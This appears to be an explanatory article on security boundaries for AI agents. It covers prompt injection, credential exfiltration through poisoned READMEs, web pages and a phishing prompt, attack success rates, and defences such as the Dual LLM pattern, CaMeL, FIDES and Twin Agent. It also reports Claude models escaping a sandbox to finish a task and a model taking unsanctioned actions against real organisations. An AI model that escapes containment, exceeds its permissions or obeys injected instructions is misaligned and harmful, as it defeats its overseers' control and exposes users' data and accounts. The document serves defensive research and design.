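# Security boundaries and sandboxing in AI agents

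## What is a security boundary in an AI agent, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it finishes its task. The actions are tool calls, such as running a command, editing a file, searching the web or sending an email. Coding agents such as Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic), OpenAI's Codex and Cursor work on a programmer's files. General assistants such as the open-source OpenClaw handle a person's mail, calendar and online accounts. Much of agent security deals with the fact that an agent has real authority over these files and accounts while spending much of its time reading text that strangers wrote.

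A security boundary separates two components and holds even when one of them misbehaves, because something else enforces it. For example, a file permission that makes the operating system stop an agent from reading the password file is a security boundary. An instruction in the model's prompt never to open that file is not, since it works only if the model complies. The organisers of the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 applied the same distinction when they added a category for coding agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that an entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and that merely persuading the model to produce strange output did not count. Contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

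### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a login test fails and to fix it. The model cannot touch the developer's files, because it only takes in text and produces text. The acting falls to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, break the loop into steps, which for this task run roughly as follows:

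1. The harness assembles an opening text from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any saved memory and the developer's request.
2. The model reads this text and returns a structured request to run the test.
3. The harness runs the test and appends the output to the list of messages.
4. The model reads the longer list and asks for a source file, then for the README (the introductory notes) of a library that the test depends on. The harness appends both.
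5. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

The model's context is everything it reads at a given step. By the fourth step, the context is a single list containing text from the harness's maker, the developer and a library author the developer has never met. If the README contains instructions, the model may follow them as if they came from the developer. This is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022.

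Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README into the context. Pirch and colleagues found that all four OpenClaw-style agents they examined fed trusted and untrusted text into a shared context, including IronClaw, whose makers had put security first, and NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a protective wrapper.

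### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

SQL injection exploits the same confusion in ordinary software. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix does not work for language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and it processes tokens from the README in the same way as tokens from the developer.

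Developers can label which passages are data, train the model to give priority to its user's instructions, and scan incoming text for suspicious phrases. The first two make an attack harder, but they only reduce the chance that the model follows an injected instruction. Scanning for known phrases is weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C concludes that nobody may ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the system's actions with safeguards that do not themselves rely on a language model.

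### Five older ideas

The word "deputy" comes from a 1988 note on the confused deputy by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a compiler with permission to write in the directory where the system kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler got its authority from one party and the file name from another, and had no way to match the two. An agent that reads a stranger's README while it holds the developer's passwords is in much the same position.

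Capabilities, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966, remove the confusion. A capability grants authority to do one specific thing with one specific object. Hardy's user would have had to supply a capability along with the output file's name, and the user had none for the billing file. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a recent version for agents, which issues permissions as expiring tokens and withdraws them when the subtask that needed them ends.

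Under the principle of least privilege, as Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated it in 1975, every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires. Pirch and colleagues apply this to agents, noting that a weather tool does not need access to private email and a spreadsheet tool does not need an unrestricted command line.

Privilege separation divides a program so that the part exposed to hostile input has few privileges. Niels Provos and colleagues did this in 2003 for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. An unprivileged process handled the network traffic, and a small privileged one performed the few operations that required an administrator's rights. In an agent, the privileged component is whatever can take consequential actions, such as sending or deleting data, making payments or reading secrets. An unprivileged component cannot take these actions,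 so it may handle untrusted material. Some designs even split the model into privileged and unprivileged parts. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, even the file checks ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text.

The reference monitor, from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, is a checkpoint that every access must pass. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. An operating system's kernel, the core that controls access to files and devices, has roughly this role for ordinary programs. Pirch and colleagues propose giving the harness the same role and treating the model as an untrusted user whose requests the harness may refuse. But in many current OpenClaw-style agents, the model's output, the tools and the file access share a single zone of trust, and some of the rules are written as sentences in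 a prompt.

### Three causes of harm and three places to defend

Anthropic sorts the risks of its own agents into three causes. The first is user misuse, from deliberate harm to a careless request for a destructive command. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach) to finish a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The third cause is outside attackers, who may use prompt injection or attack the harness by conventional means.

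Defenders can work in three places. They can restrict the environment with sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on network traffic. They can work on the model with training, prompts and classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous input or actions). They can also control the external content that reaches the model by vetting its sources and limiting what each tool may do. Restricting the environment addresses all of the causes at once, because it limits what the agent can reach, regardless of why it tries. In Anthropic's example, if a password never enters the sandbox, no malicious user, over-inventive model or attacker can send it out from there.

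A test Anthropic ran in February 2026 shows the difference. A researcher on its internal attack team emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code and asked the employee to run it. The prompt contained routine setup steps, along with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences check for departures from what the user wants, but this instruction came from the user, and the defences relied on the assumption that a user's words express the user's own intentions. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented this, through limits on outgoing traffic and restrictions on access to the credential files. It added that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

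Security boundaries also matter because agents can do more damage as companies give them more access. Anthropic distinguishes the chance of a failure, which better training lowers, from the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller blast radius than one that can write to it, however well either model behaves. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

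A security boundary does not prevent harm inside the permitted area, so an agent with write access to a folder can still destroy its contents. The boundary is also software and can have bugs. In Anthropic's most consequential incident, the part that failed was a network proxy the company had written itself. An agent also needs some access to be useful, so every deployment leaves some dangerous actions possible, and the model's behaviour still matters for those.

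### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the single-attempt rate, or about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates climb more slowly, probably because nearly all attacks fail in some scenarios, while in others they succeed early. Even so, the single-attempt rate badly understates the exposure to an attacker who can try again.

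Attack success rates have since dropped sharply on fixed tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from public competitions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within fifteen. After fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. But even a low rate leaves some users exposed when attacks are easy to copy. If the 0.1% rate held for real inboxes, a malicious email sent to a thousand agents would still compromise about one of them.

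Attackers who adapt do much better than a fixed list. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each, then built a stronger version with longer training. Anthropic reports these rates for Fable 5.1, along with tests of agents that operate a graphical screen or a browser:

| Setting | Successful attempts without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
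|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Graphical screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% |

The added safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since the attacker trained on the same scenarios it faced and real attackers rarely get so many tries. The browser result understates the risk, because the attacks came from earlier tests against an older model and did not adapt to Fable 5.1.

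The stronger coding attacker succeeded only when Claude Opus 4.8 answered, an older model that takes over when a cybersecurity classifier flags a request. None of the 2,826 requests that the newer model, Fable 5.1, answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous requests away from Fable 5.1. The distinction hardly matters to users because the fallback is part of the product.

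Good results on one test have not carried over reliably to the next. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt on a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. Fable 5.1 showed the reverse pattern in the adaptive tests that Anthropic published in September. It was far more vulnerable in coding than on a graphical screen, and the successful coding attacks came through the fallback model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Anthropic's September results, which included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. These figures suggest that injection has become harder, but they give no rate low enough to substitute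 for a security boundary when the agent holds something valuable.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a way to identify the agents in which a successful prompt injection could do the most damage, without measuring the model. An agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that lead the model to gather the private data and send it out through the external channel.

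The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, that had all of these parts. According to Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a poisoned integration guide on the web led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by visiting a malicious site with the tool's browser. No effective boundary separated the workspace's secrets from that browser. A browser that can visit any address can also send data to it, but the design treated the browser as a way of reading and the web page as reference material.

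The trifecta tests only for data theft. Untrusted content and one powerful tool are enough to make an agent delete files or send payments, even if it has no way to send data out. David C relays a broader rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading mail from strangers could then use only the tools its owner would give a stranger. This rule is awkward to follow because people usually want the agent to act on the mail it reads.

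## Can the part of an agent that reads untrusted text be kept from acting?

A designer can largely prevent this by splitting the agent, so that one part reads untrusted text but has no tools, while another part holds the tools but never reads that text. This applies OpenSSH's privilege separation to the model itself. An attacker who injects instructions can then no longer choose the agent's actions, but can still corrupt the information those actions use. The split also makes many ordinary tasks harder, and much of the later research tries to recover the lost usefulness without giving attackers control of the agent's actions again.

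Many agents have no such division. Pirch and colleagues found that four OpenClaw-style agents kept every tool's results in a shared context, so the output of a malicious or faulty tool could influence every later call. An operating system gives each program its own memory and lets programs exchange data only through explicit channels, but none of the four agents had an equivalent. Old material left their contexts only as a side effect, when the user asked for a summary or the context overflowed. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data it needs.

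### The Dual LLM pattern

Many later designs build on the one Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between the two models.

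The privileged model handles untrusted data only by name. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as a variable called $VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
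3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The user reads the summary, but the privileged model sees neither the summary nor the email. If the email contained an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model read it, and that model cannot delete anything. Willison allows one exception to the use of variables. When the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

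Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also work through the user. A hostile email can produce a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a website. The design also treats whatever the user types or pastes in as trusted, but in Anthropic's phishing test an employee ran an attacker's prompt.

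### CaMeL

The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) to close it. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In it, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's email address.

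CaMeL begins by having the privileged model write a plan. This model has seen the request but not the notes, and it writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("last meeting")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=Email)
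document = fetch_file(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one operation at a time. When it reaches a question for the quarantined model, it gives that model the notes and stores the answer. The program can require the answer to be a particular type, such as an email address.

While the program runs, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities because they determine what the program may do with each value. A value derived from another inherits its origin, so the interpreter treats *address*, which comes from *notes*, as no more trustworthy than the notes.

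Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against that tool's policy. The policies might always allow looking up the notes, but allow sending an email only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user. Software outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action in this way is called a policy gate. Agents can also use policy gates without splitting the model.

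Suppose an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The agent won't follow it, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the notes were opened, the program contains no such step, and the quarantined model cannot call tools.

The attacker does better by changing the data. A false line in the notes, or an instruction aimed at the quarantined model, could set *address* to the attacker's own email address. That value has the right type, so under the Dual LLM pattern the controller would send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's policy check catches the change at the last step, because the label shows that the address came from the notes and the policy does not recognise it as a trusted recipient.

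The attacker could also change the name of the document, so that the program fetches a salary list and tries to send it to the real Bob. The policy can block this if the file's label does not list Bob as a permitted reader. If Bob may read both files, the policy allows the wrong document to be sent. The policy can enforce rules about where data came from and who may see it, but it cannot check whether a permitted value is the correct one.

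Bob's genuine address comes from the notes too. Unless it also appears in a list that the system trusts, such as the user's contacts, the policy will stop the legitimate email and the user will have to decide. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and that users who face constant questions may start to approve everything. The design also has a privacy benefit, because the quarantined model has the easier job and a small model on the user's own computer might do it. The company that supplies the planning model would then never see the user's documents.

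### How CaMeL performs in tests

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel accounts. It pairs the tasks with injections hidden in tool results. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, reports a full run of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%) without an attack and 31.0% of the tasks under attack. SecureClaw, which keeps the ordinary tool-calling loop, completed 59 of the 97 tasks, but a small share of attacks succeeded. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly low utility for CaMeL with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL reduced attack success from 41.5% to zero, but it also reduced utility from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save computing time, this test gave CaMeL's planner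 three attempts at each task instead of ten. *Twin Agent* puts the utility in the original CaMeL paper at about 35%.

Both results come from developers of competing systems. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a higher completion rate of 67%. Differences in the planning model and settings probably account for much of the gap, because CaMeL can only be as useful as the programs its planner writes. The security results are more consistent than the completion rates.

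CaMeL's security depends on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports runs of CaMeL with the policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the model was MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but utility collapsed. Separating the models therefore does little against some attacks without good policies, and the policies account for much of the lost utility.

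The same runs showed that a plan fixed in advance does not protect the agent if the plan takes its steps from untrusted data. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials without policy checks, the planning model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool and ran that tool, so whoever wrote the file again controlled the agent's steps. Turning on the policy checks blocked the attack.

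CaMeL's evaluation counted two injections as successful. In one, the user asked the agent to act on a document, and the document directed a payment. CaMeL is not designed to stop this kind of attack. The other was a scoring error: the agent quoted hotel reviews, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems ended up with the same few cases, and treats them as a limit of the whole approach. If the user tells the agent to obey a document, a label on the document cannot separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added.

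### FIDES and the arithmetic of labels

CaMeL writes its program before it reads any untrusted text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time, and applies labels within it.

Each piece of data in FIDES has a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part, in its more detailed form, is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a trusted report, while Bob, Carol and Dan may read an untrusted email. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Bob and Carol may read it.

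FIDES applies two basic rules before a tool call:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it and all of its arguments are trusted.
- A message may go out only if every recipient belongs to the set of people who may read its contents.

The confidentiality rule limits where the data can go, but it does not by itself stop an injection from triggering a call. Designers can loosen the integrity rule for particular tools. For a messaging tool, they might require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but accept an untrusted message body, so that the agent can send a colleague the results of a web search. The looser rule would still block an address for Bob that came from untrusted notes.

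Nobody can reliably trace which words in a context shaped a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read. A single untrusted email in the planner's context would make every later decision untrusted and rule out further consequential actions. FIDES therefore hides data in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does, but only when the data would make the context's label more restrictive. In a list of bank transactions, the planner might see the dates and amounts while the free-text descriptions stay hidden. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern because both keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

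Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An ordinary agent without policy checks fell for 152 injections. FIDES fell for 21 with its checks off, because nothing then stopped the planner from opening the variables and carrying on, and for none with its checks on. Utility without attacks was as follows:

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
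|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four suites, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for one without protection. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which used the variables more reliably, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Newer models may do better. But FIDES fails some tasks by design, such as the banking tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file.

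The clean security result is also partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company that deploys such a system has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from, and an attacker can exploit any field the company wrongly marks as trusted.

An agent can still make bad decisions when the labels are correct. In one banking task, GPT-4o was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious by its amount, without reading the description, and changed the password. FIDES allowed the change because everything the model had read was trusted.

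FIDES can also leak information indirectly. Its labels stop the agent from copying secret data into a message, but someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer something about the secret. Tallam and Miller raise the same concern about CaMeL, where the number of times a step repeats can depend on confidential data. Preventing this completely would mean forbidding almost any outward action after the agent has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

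### Patterns for narrower agents

An agent with a limited job may not need so much machinery. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents that cannot do arbitrary tasks, on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a consequential action. They describe six patterns:

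| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
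| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted data only through variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program in advance, as in CaMeL | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action that the prompt leads to, but not the wording of the reply |

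A narrow design such as map-reduce can greatly limit what an attacker gains from untrusted text. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, instructions hidden in one of them could make it send other documents elsewhere. If a separate model reads each file and can only answer yes or no, a hostile file can at most be mistaken for an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by planting a fake invoice.

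Context minimisation deals with a different threat, in which the user is the attacker. A customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database query and then deletes the message, so the model that writes the quotation never reads it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application. Several patterns suit an email assistant or a tool that screens job applications. For a software engineering agent, the most open-ended of the ten, they suggest only the Dual LLM pattern.

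### Separating third-party apps

Untrusted text also enters an agent through apps from other developers. Each app comes with a description in ordinary language, and a conventional system loads all the descriptions into one context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) instead runs every app in its own operating-system process, a simple kind of sandbox, with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the data it needs. Apps cannot contact each other directly. Their messages travel through ordinary software in the hub, in a format each app declares beforehand, and the user has to approve the exchange.

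In one demonstration, a user asks for the cheaper of two taxi services, and one app's description contains an instruction to add ten dollars to the other app's fare. The attack worked when both apps shared a context. It failed in IsolateGPT because the instruction reached only the malicious app's own model, which could not affect the other app's fare.

Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. Against a comparison system with a shared context, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a request for the user's permission, and the hub attached a warning to each one. An attack could succeed only if the user ignored the warning, so a user who approved every request would be exposed to 7.6% of the attacks.

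Both systems gave the correct final answer in 95% of tasks that required several apps to cooperate, so isolation did not make the system less capable. But IsolateGPT was slower, because the hub and each app have to make their own plans. The extra time was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests, but requests involving ten to thirteen apps took 127 seconds on average instead of 58. In a sample of requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

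IsolateGPT stops an injection in one app from spreading to another, such as from email to the user's cloud storage, but it does not prevent the first app from being taken over. A malicious email can still hijack the email app and misuse its permissions, although the user has to approve irreversible actions such as sending a message. Protecting the email app itself would require separating the part that reads messages from the part that sends them.

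### When the agent has to read before it can plan

The main objection to planning in advance is that the plan cannot use what the agent finds along the way. This does not matter for many tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions works whatever the data is, such as sending a colleague a summary of three emails. A task is data-dependent if the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. By their count, only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, but the share is about 43% in both banking and Slack.

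At nearly every step of debugging, what an agent should do next depends on the data it reads. An agent investigating a failed login test cannot know which file to open until it has seen the error. Hu and colleagues tested this with 232 bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of them, while a strictly divided agent fixed none. But in their divided agent, the part that read the reports could not send anything to the part that wrote the code. That is stricter than Willison's pattern, which allows variables and fixed categories.

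AgentDojo may make defences in general look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces tasks in which the agent has to respond more to changing circumstances. All the defended agents that used GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended one. Even the best defence, Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, fell from about 80% utility on AgentDojo to 53.4% on AgentDyn.

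One reply is to plan again as the work proceeds. But a new plan is better than the old one only if the planner has learned something, and if it learns by reading untrusted text, the attacker regains influence over the steps. Replanning therefore needs some restricted way of telling the planner what happened. It can also use many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares versions of CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a graphical screen. The CaMeL version, which plans once, had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. The FIDES version, which calls the planner again at every step with the full history, had an overhead of 29.6 times for similar utility.

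Another reply is to let the planner see untrusted information only in a restricted form. In FIDES, the planner can query the quarantined model and limit its output to yes or no, or to one item from a list. Suppose a user asks the agent to check recent emails and create a calendar entry if anyone has requested a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns yes or no. If the result is yes, the planner has it extract the details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. A hostile email can still cause a false meeting or supply the wrong time, but a single yes or no cannot carry an instruction to do something else.

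Even this answer makes the planner's context untrusted, so the policy needs an exception for it. FIDES supports such exceptions by recording each value's type in its label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature in their AgentDojo evaluation because they considered it unnecessary for most of the tasks.

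### Twin Agent

Hu and colleagues argue that fixed answer types suit predictable jobs but not open-ended ones, because nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. Their Twin Agent design lets free text cross the boundary but keeps it very short. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take privileged actions, which are left to a Safe Agent that does not read the untrusted material. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next. The hint can be brief because it only has to supply information the Safe Agent lacks, such as the name of a faulty function.

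Ordinary software enforces the maximum length, which was 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 on the other benchmarks. A separate model call screens the hints for injections. Hu and colleagues base the design on their observation that successful attacks on the newest models tend to need long injections, while a useful hint can be short. They report these results for attacks that did not adapt to the defence:

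| Benchmark | Model | Utility: undefended / Twin Agent | Attack success: undefended / Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with injections | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% / 62.5% | 97.0% / 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% / 62.9% | 41.5% / 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (finance and customer records) | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 10.0% / 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (finance and customer records) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% / 93.3% | 26.7% / 3.3% |

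On average, Twin Agent kept nearly all of the utility that CaMeL lost on AgentDojo, but its utility on the Slack tasks dropped from 90.5% to 66.7%. Fixing a bug with Twin Agent cost about twice as much as with the undefended agent.

Hu and colleagues then attacked the coding version using knowledge of its design. They assumed, correctly, that the attacker could take over the Explore Agent completely and use it to send hostile hints. The Safe Agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. At least one hostile hint passed the screening in 57 tasks, but the Safe Agent usually checked the hint against the code and went on to look for the real bug. When the researchers reran each of the 11 compromised tasks five times, the attack never succeeded again. They attributed the original successes to chance but accepted that any success is a security failure. An attacker who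 can submit many bug reports has more chances to succeed.

The length limit is a security boundary because software enforces it whatever the models do. Whether a hint within the limit can mislead the Safe Agent still depends on the model, so Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. The coding test also treated only the bug report as hostile. The Safe Agent read the code repository directly, so malicious instructions in a README would have reached it without passing through the hint channel.

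### When one agent summarises for another

Some agents delegate reading to sub-agents, which work in separate contexts and report back. This resembles the Dual LLM pattern, except that the sub-agent's summary goes straight into the context of the main agent, which has the tools. Willison warned against this kind of chaining in 2023, because hostile text can lead the first model to repeat the injected instruction, or a modified version of it, in its output.

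The summary could even be more dangerous than the original page. A web page is marked as outside content, which the model may have learned to distrust and the harness may scan. The summary comes from the agent's own sub-agent, so its origin is no longer obvious, and the main agent may be more likely to follow an injected instruction in it. The size of this effect is uncertain, but the attack can work even if the main agent trusts the summary no more than the page, because the main agent has powers that the sub-agent lacked.

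This is another confused deputy problem, in which one agent uses another's authority. Rashidi describes a defence, SEAgent, that treats it as one. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves between agents and tools, and applies access rules to those movements.

Memory can carry the same problem into later sessions. Pirch and colleagues point out that agents condense their contexts into stored notes, and that injected text can survive this process and influence how the agent behaves later. They recommend tracking where each item in memory came from.

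In FIDES, the quarantined model's answer takes the combined label of everything the model read, so a summary of an untrusted page is also untrusted. Costa and colleagues consider letting a system relabel a document as trusted once an injection detector has cleared it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

Labels can protect a group of agents only if they stay attached to data as it passes from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to such groups and tests it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Most of the loss in utility came from applying CaMeL to individual agents. Extending it across the group generally reduced utility only a little further, and the strongest models lost the least overall.

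## What decides whether a proposed action may run?

A gate between the model and its tools allows or blocks each proposed action. The harness can ask the user, ask a second model, check the command against a list of allowed or blocked commands, or apply a fixed policy to the details of the action, as CaMeL does. Because the gate checks the action itself, it can stop mistakes as well as attacks.

| Gate | What decides | What someone must write beforehand | How a harmful action gets through |
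|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | The user, prompt by prompt | Nothing | The user stops reading the prompts |
| Classifier | A second model | General rules about harm and consent | The model misjudges what the user agreed to |
| Command list | Software that matches the command's text | The commands to forbid or allow | A different command has the same effect |
| Fixed policy | Software that checks the action's type and details | Rules for each kind of action | The rules permit it |

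If nothing checks a proposed action before it runs, only the model's own judgement can stop an injected instruction from taking effect. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that judgement fails. Its test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real MCP servers, programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The 122 tools control cloud machines, databases, email and files. The researchers combined 100 ordinary requests with malicious instructions, each with a plausible reason attached, and ran 500 attacks on each of four models in two modes. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step as it went and 79.05% when it first wrote a plan, which served only as guidance. The average was 84.80%.

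These rates come from carefully built attacks on undefended agents with models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models resist injection much better in the tests that Anthropic reports. In GrantBox, the models sometimes asked for confirmation before destroying data but were more likely to carry out less obvious sabotage, such as mislabelling unfinished tasks.

### Asking the user

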